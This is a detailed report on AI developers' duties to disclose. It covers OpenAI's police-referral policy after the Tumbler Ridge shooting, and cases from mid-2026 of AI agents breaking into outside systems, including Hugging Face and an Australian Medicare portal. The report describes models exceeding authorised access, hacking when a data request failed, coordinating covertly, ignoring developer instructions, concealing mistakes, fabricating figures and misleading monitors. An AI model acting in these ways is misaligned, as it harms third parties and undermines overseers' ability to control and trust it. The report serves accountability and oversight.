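The public learned of the ban later that month from the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and that the people who then reviewed it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

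Victims' families dispute this account. Lawsuits filed in April alleged that safety staff had recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. One of those complaints relied on the Journal's article, as Jones and Novak Jones reported, so it does not independently confirm the Journal's reporting. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), new and more specific complaints in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, rejected their recommendation to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

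No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the people who made the final decision were responsible for the company's image and so had a reason to avoid a referral that might become public. O'Leary does not say in the letter who made the decision.

The day after the shooting, OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with provincial officials. The province says the company did not mention the account at the meeting and asked for the RCMP's contact details the next day. The police named Van Rootselaar on the day of the meeting, so OpenAI's representatives may not have known yet that she had been a customer. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman confirming that OpenAI got in touch "after the incident". The company then found that she had opened a second account and shared that with the police too.

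The shooting came between 225 and 254 days after the ban, depending on which day in June the ban took effect. OpenAI had to ask for a contact, which suggests that it had no ready channel to the RCMP the previous summer, even if it had wanted to use one.

### From a software flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can reach the police:

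1. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, among other tools.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. A small share of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
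4. OpenAI notifies law enforcement if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most of OpenAI's enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. OpenAI gives no time limit for any of the steps.

Human review is one weak point. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Reviewers can also reverse a correct automated flag. The complaint in a lawsuit over an alleged stalker says OpenAI's software shut down his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". A safety team member restored it the next day, although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge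 Says*.

OpenAI has changed its threshold for referring users to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, the company wrote that it notifies the police when the risk is imminent and credible, and that a user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary told the ministers that under the newer criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

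She also wrote that work on those criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time. The letter does not mention any such search.

"Imminent" is the hardest part of the test to defend. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, and they allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025, about five months after the ban. On that evidence, OpenAI may well have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But if a company bans a user who is dangerous but not yet ready to act, it probably gives up its best chance of noticing when she becomes ready, because it can no longer monitor her unless it spots her next account.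 A police force can keep a file open and check again in the autumn.

The same gap affects more than shootings. According to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a Korean summary of another Wall Street Journal report, ChatGPT received hundreds of queries about biological weapons and poisons after the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the users but did not notify investigators. Someone learning to make a poison may be months from using it, so a test of imminence will tend to miss them.

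### Ottawa's demands and the lawsuits

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa on 24 February. He wanted companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", and said afterwards that OpenAI had presented no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026)). Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them very quickly. The Logic reported that ministers planned to make the changes through two bills, on privacy and online harms.

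In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria with Canadian advice, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. In early March, Altman also agreed in a half-hour video call with Solomon to bring Canadian experts in mental health and law into the office that assesses threats. The promise of direct police contacts is probably the most useful, and outsiders can check whether they exist. Improvements to the referral criteria are harder to verify because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria its investigators use.

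Altman later apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit on 9 March (Fortune, 2026). By early September, there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the newest claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own suit in California (Mall, *B.C. is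 filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

These suits could do more than any of the promises to change what companies report. If a court finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn, every developer will have to reconsider its threshold and may start referring doubtful cases to protect itself. If the suits survive the motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs may obtain the internal messages from June 2025, which would show who made the decision and why.

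American officials have also opened investigations, which concern what ChatGPT told its users as much as whom OpenAI warned. In April, Florida's attorney general began a criminal inquiry into advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave a gunman before a 2025 university shooting that killed two people. OpenAI replied that the chatbot was "not responsible" (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). By June, several states were jointly investigating possible harm to users (Fortune, 2026).

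### How many users OpenAI reports

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or roughly two a day. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell how much the company's practice changed after Tumbler Ridge.

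OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives more exact counts for other kinds of contact with authorities, though for a different period.

| Contact | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refers a user to the police | July to September | More than 200 |
| A government asks for data in an emergency | January to June | 28 |
| A government asks for the content of a user's account | January to June | 146 |
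| A government asks for other user data | January to June | 620 |
| OpenAI reports suspected child abuse material | January to June | 126,597 |

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and specifies the clearing house that receives the reports. That probably explains why OpenAI can give this count exactly but publishes only a rounded minimum for threats of violence, where it decides when to report and to whom.

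OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released with an electronic tag on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested around 20 June, before the quarter that OpenAI was counting. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable because the replies could show whether the conversation was a fantasy or whether the chatbot encouraged him.

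A case in Florida is better evidence that a referral can work. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where she spent her time and how he would wait for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police, and the man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

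OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include referrals by country or their results. It still discloses more about referrals than Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which appear to have published no comparable threshold or count. The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. In June 2026 two members of Congress wrote to both OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides (Foushee and Thompson, 2026).

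### Privacy, false alarms and people in distress

When OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, many people were angry that it was reading their chats. Futurism asked how reviewers could judge a stranger's tone, how OpenAI would find out where a user was, and what would stop "swatters" from faking threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's home. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced pressure to report more users, but experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* still urged caution about a new reporting law. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that it would be better to make companies more open about how they handle such cases.

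Arithmetic supports some of this caution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, that 500 of them are planning an attack, and that software flags 90 percent of the planners and one in 10,000 innocent users. The software would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and kept 90 percent of the planners, the company would refer about 405 planners and 500 innocent people. More than half of its referrals would be mistakes, even though the software and reviewers in this example are probably more accurate than any that exist.

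The harm from a mistaken referral depends on what the police do next. If they quietly check their records, the user suffers little harm, but officers at the door can be frightening, and dangerous if the person is in a mental health crisis. OpenAI cited this kind of distress as a reason not to refer people too readily. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some it might have steered towards help, and a count of referrals would not show this harm.

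In its August 2025 policy, OpenAI tried to protect such people by not referring cases of self-harm. But self-harm is often hard to separate from violence against others. The man in Florida said he would shoot himself after killing his former girlfriend, and Van Rootselaar had a long history of mental illness, including self-harm. A reviewer who sees suicide as the main risk in such a conversation may treat all of it as private.

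A call in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting. Police had visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over her mental health, most recently that spring. They had also once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the attack according to a relative. But the police didn't have her account of the violence she was imagining, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns or the visits. Either set of facts alone might have seemed sad but ordinary. Together they would have been much more alarming, and a police officer who had both might at least have opposed returning the guns. Investigators have given conflicting accounts of whether any of those guns was used in the attack, so even that might not have prevented it.

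The best argument for a threshold lower than imminence is that the company cannot tell how serious a threat is without facts that only the police hold. This supports a limited kind of referral, in which a specialist unit first checks its own records and sends officers only if it finds something. Canada's direct contact with OpenAI could work this way, but a lower threshold would also give police many more private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Whether that is worth it depends largely on how often a referral concerns a real danger, and the police forces that received OpenAI's 200 referrals are better placed than the company to know.

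## Summer 2026: AI models that broke into other companies' systems

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The developers had to decide whether to report what their own models had done, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI had to decide whether to report a customer.

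In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The model usually runs without its normal safeguards. That is reasonable as long as the model cannot reach anyone else's computers, but in these cases it could. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment the company had meant to isolate. The other three companies used tests from Irregular, a security start-up, and a set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet.

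| Developer | Event | Developer learned | Victims told | Government told before publication | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 to 12 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face found the intrusion | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI told others later | Not known | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three cases | April or later | 24 July, from its own search | From 27 July | Not known | 30 July, from Anthropic |
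| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August, from its own search | Yes, date not disclosed | Not known | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Probably late July, from Irregular | Not known | Not known | 5 August, from the press |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Yes, date not disclosed | Not known | 18 September, from the press |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and accessed some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the next week, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model was responsible, and that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model. Investigators may therefore have spent several days looking for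 a human attacker who did not exist. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Accounts differ on who discovered the breach. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its own security team discovered the models' unusual activity and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI identified its models only after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI's team could have noticed the unusual activity without knowing where it led.

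OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Texas congressman Casar (2026) wrote to the company that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it had let the tests continue both times. The first warning came 13 days before the intrusion began, so a better response might have prevented it.

OpenAI published one day after making the connection, the shortest delay of the four companies. Its first account was far from complete. Later investigations found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation. According to Casar, they had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not trace the agents' use of message boards back to May. CyberScoop reported that Senator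 Josh Hawley opened his own investigation in September and accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August technical report. He sent the company 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Three developers and one faulty set-up

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company told Irregular and tried to tell all three victims on 27 July. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and later notified the third.

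The earliest of these cases dates from April, so it went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic then took three days to start telling the victims and six to tell the public. It acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, was "taken aback" by how long the three companies took to detect such behaviour.

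Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident and promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Irregular told Reuters that the incident involved the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

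Google took the longest to go public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped when it identified the systems as real. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. If Irregular did so after hearing from Anthropic on 27 July, Google would have known 49 to 53 days before the public did. Meta would have known at most nine days before the public, unless it had found the intrusion itself.

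### Whether any government heard first

There is no public evidence that any of the four developers told a government about the break-ins before the news came out. The only confirmed early report to the authorities came from a victim, Hugging Face. Some of the developers may have contacted the FBI in confidence, but none has named an agency and a date.

Anthropic wrote that it had notified Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of a public software registry, but did not mention any government. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected entities. Blunt Rochester (2026), a senator from Delaware, asked Meta on 7 August whether it had notified any federal agency and, if so, which one, when and with what information. She also asked when Meta had told the victim, and gave it until 7 September to reply. If Meta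 replied, its answers do not seem to be public.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with the authorities but did not say when. Casar had also asked whether OpenAI had shared information with any agency, and he complained on 2 September that the company had named none in its reply.

Officials' reactions suggest that Congress learned of the incident from OpenAI's announcement, while the White House could have heard earlier. A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner said he spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). Two House subcommittee leaders relied on "public reporting" when they asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats'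 *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*).

In early August, the White House briefed AI companies on its testing framework. Hours after the meeting ended, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, according to Semafor. It is unclear whether the officials at the meeting already knew about them.

It is also hard to say which governments should have been told, because Anthropic, Meta and Google did not name the organisations their models broke into. Outsiders cannot tell which countries those organisations were in or whether any handled sensitive public work.

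### Google's reason for not publishing

Google did not think the May intrusions required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google was probably right under California law, because officials there did not consider even the Hugging Face attack serious enough to fall under SB 53.

Google's position can also be defended on practical grounds. The company contacted the victims, and Irregular fixed its test environment. Anthropic had already described the underlying mistake, so other developers did not need Google's account to protect themselves. Naming the victims could have invited further attacks on them, though Google could have published without names, as Anthropic did.

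Blunt Rochester had set out the opposing view six weeks earlier, in her letter to Meta. She did not know about Google's case then, but her argument applies to it. She wrote that the incidents at several companies together formed "an alarming pattern", and that the country could not wait for a more consequential one before it created disclosure obligations. On this view, companies should make even minor intrusions public because they help show how common the problem is. OpenAI made a similar point two days before Google's confirmation, arguing that outsiders should be able to check the evidence behind decisions about AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

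The order of events supports the critics. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and Irregular apparently alerted the other developers because Anthropic had searched. Google may therefore have learned of the May intrusions because a rival published. If OpenAI had taken Google's view of disclosure in July, at least three victims of other companies' models might still not know about the intrusions.

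Google also stayed silent while governments were making decisions. In August the White House completed its testing framework and California legislators held a hearing on the incidents. Unless Google had told them privately, they were working from a list that omitted one of the largest developers. Google could have prevented this by notifying them confidentially, so its argument is a much weaker reason for not telling governments than for not telling everyone.

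### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intends. According to ABC News, the framework covers such things as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. If OpenAI applies "new" strictly, a repeat of a familiar kind of break-in might not be covered, even if it did more damage than the original.

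Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, disclosure takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

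OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the reviewers have wrongly held back a case can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI's own staff therefore make the decision at every stage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary" but was a step in the right direction.

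OpenAI published six reports with the framework, all about behaviour that it had found during training or testing:

- An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, which affected 27 of its notes.
- Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looked for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the data it wanted and made up the figures.
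- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software store to exchange messages.
- Agents working together put a file on public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

The oldest of these events happened in October 2025, at least 320 days before OpenAI made it public. OpenAI may have discovered the event much later, so this gap does not show how long the company knew about it before then. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that in the concealed-mistakes case, a monitor that checked 20 percent of the training samples caught the behaviour after six weeks. The six- and 12-day targets do not shorten such delays in detection.

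The short deadlines also apply mainly to cases that governments have less need to hear about quickly. A model that lies in its notes gives researchers important evidence, but no outsider has to repair anything. A model's break-in at another organisation involves a third party, so it would normally go on the track with no fixed deadline. The same would presumably apply to the intrusion into an Australian government portal that became public eight days later.

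The framework is about publication, as Fried and Sabin and the Associated Press describe it. Neither account mentions an agency that OpenAI must notify or a deadline for notifying one. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations", and the company wants to work out more objective criteria with regulators and others. Under the usual practice of responsible disclosure, OpenAI would tell the owner of a vulnerable system before publishing, so a government could get early notice if the system were its own, but not simply because it is responsible for public safety.

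### What outsiders found

Some of the evidence on earlier activity came from Transluce, an independent research lab with no access to OpenAI's logs. Transluce found traces of the agents in the records of urlquery.net, a public service that opens web pages for its users and logs the results. AI developers could not edit or withhold those records.

In these records, Transluce found three cases between 25 May and 21 June in which agents doing ordinary data-gathering tasks tried to attack the websites they were using. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian health institute mentioned earlier. All three attempts failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce traced the same pattern, in which an agent turned to hacking after a normal request failed, back to 6 March. Other traces of agent activity may go back to November 2025, two months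 before the oldest of Anthropic's four cases. In September, Transluce also reported attempted attacks on North American government sites.

The method can detect only agents that used this one service, so it misses most activity. It also gives weaker evidence of who was responsible than a developer's own logs do. Transluce connected two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing.

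Outside researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew of this by June and took steps to cut off access. Blumenthal (2026), a senator from Connecticut, asked the company on 9 September when it had found out and why it had not disclosed the activity. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and chose to fix the problem without disclosing it.

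OpenAI has since begun a much larger search. On 25 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and testing, according to Ortutay, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the company has said it must go through "petabytes" (millions of gigabytes) of activity logs, which will take months, and that it has been notifying "dozens of third parties". Those notices could concern anything from an unwanted visit to a website to a successful break-in, so the number of third parties is not a count of intrusions.

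### Test behaviour and real harm

Headlines about "rogue" models mixed several kinds of event. In some, testers had told a model to attack something and it attacked the wrong target. In others, nobody had asked for an attack. Some happened only in simulations. The table shows what the models were told to do separately from how outsiders were affected.

| Case | Had anyone asked the model to hack? | Known effect on outsiders |
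|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, in a test | Agents accessed internal datasets and credentials |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes, in a test | Models entered real systems; one downloaded users' data and deleted records |
| AISI's test in July | Yes, with internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people |
| Attempts that Transluce found | No | None succeeded |
| Anthropic's later re-creations | Yes, in a simulation | None |

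The test setting affects how worried an ordinary customer should be. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave this way unless someone has told it to carry out a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But the test setting makes no difference to an organisation that has lost its data, and is a poor reason not to tell that organisation's government.

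The failed attempts that Transluce found did the least damage, but they may be more worrying as evidence about the models because the agents had only been looking for public data. Simulations can help show how readily a model behaves this way. When Anthropic re-created one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic was unsure how well those rates predict real-world behaviour.

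Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It attributed this mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. Its account of which models had broken into which systems did not change. A government that receives an early notice can therefore act on the reported facts while treating the company's explanation as provisional.

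### What the missed case means for counts

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but the agents missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. It contained a fourth case, in addition to the three Anthropic had already reported.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not missed another serious break-in, though it may have missed milder ones. An AI reviewer can also be fooled. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the three incidents it had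 first reported, they missed the one that most worried the company because they were misled by Claude's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Neither Google nor Meta is publicly known to have made a comparable search. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether any of its models had gained unauthorised access before. Casar asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not say how many there were. The public totals of four cases for Anthropic, three for Google and one for Meta may therefore reflect how thoroughly each company searched.

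The companies and institutes also count different things. Anthropic's four incidents consist of seven test runs, while the single incident at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. AISI counted individual actions and found 19, in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8 percent of runs). The three cases Anthropic first reported came from six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004 percent). Most of the difference between these rates is probably due to the set-up, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and most of Anthropic's runs presumably had none. Officials could not safely use either rate to estimate how often this happens at OpenAI or Google.

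## The Australian Medicare portal: 84 days from intrusion to notice

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported that one of its models had found a way into a Medicare server. No other notice from a developer to a government is as well documented. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from these records.

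### How the agent got in

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5am on Friday 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

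*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement about the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had run commands, retrieved internal files and written files to the server, and said the agent did this while still looking for the spending figure.

Unlike the models that broke into Hugging Face and other companies, the agent in the Medicare case had not been asked to hack anything. The case began like the failed attempts that Transluce found, but this agent succeeded.

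The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not very high, and said his concern was that nobody had asked it to climb. This was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government computer systems.

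### Who was responsible for which delay

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Marles | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
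| 14 September | Staff start checking the flaw; an OpenAI executive meets senior officials | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports on other incidents | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI safety bodies hear | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

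The usual figure of 84 days from intrusion to notice mixes two time zones. It runs from 18 June, the date of the intrusion in California, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. It was still 9 September in California when the email arrived, so just under 83 days had passed. The difference hardly matters over almost three months, but an extra day would matter under a 72-hour reporting rule.

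The detection delay was at most 54 days. OpenAI found the intrusion during the review of old agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have found the intrusion sooner with better monitoring, and so could Services Australia, since someone had run commands on its server. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

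At least 29 days passed between the discovery of the breach and the notice. OpenAI alone was responsible for that delay, because the agency could not act on a breach it did not know about.

The next nine days were mostly the government's responsibility. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so its staff first saw the email on a Friday afternoon, more than 35 hours after it arrived. They began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. That day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute four days later.

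In its email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and provide evidence. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing that day. The government therefore went 11 days without information it could have requested as soon as staff read the email.

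OpenAI sent nothing for about the first three quarters of the 38 days between its internal record and the news reaching the prime minister's office. It also bears some responsibility for the remaining delay, because it chose a slow channel.

### What the email told Services Australia

OpenAI reported the "security vulnerability" in a five-paragraph email to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Albanese complained that the company had used no other channel. OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

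OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". It also said it had found no sign that the model had deleted data or set up lasting access. But its public statement 19 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. Either the company had learned more by then, or one of the two accounts was wrong. The difference matters because an agency that thinks its passwords and access keys weren't taken has less reason to replace them.

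A public inbox is a normal place for a security researcher to report a flaw, and Services Australia treated the email as a routine report, in which staff confirm the flaw and then fix it. But OpenAI's model had already used this flaw to enter the server and read internal files. The agency needed to find out what the model had taken and whether it had entered other systems, and to warn the rest of the government. OpenAI made a slow response more likely by presenting the break-in as a vulnerability. But the email also described what the model had done on the server, so the staff who read it on Friday could have recognised an intrusion.

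### The meetings and reports that left it out

OpenAI had better channels, including a meeting on 1 September between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Marles, who later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it at least 20 days earlier. The public record does not show whether Altman knew. If he didn't, OpenAI's staff had let him meet Australia's deputy prime minister without telling him that the company's agent had broken into an Australian government server.

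On 14 September Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI vice president who had written to Canadian ministers about Tumbler Ridge, met senior Australian officials. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that she does not appear to have raised the breach either. The email was four days old by then, so she may have assumed the officials knew about it. They probably did not, since Services Australia was still checking whether the flaw existed. If she had mentioned it, the prime minister's office might have heard up to five days sooner.

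Two days later OpenAI introduced its framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six incident reports, none of them about Australia. Hashim notes that the framework "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI had known about the portal intrusion for at least a month, and there was little doubt that a break-in at a government agency was significant.

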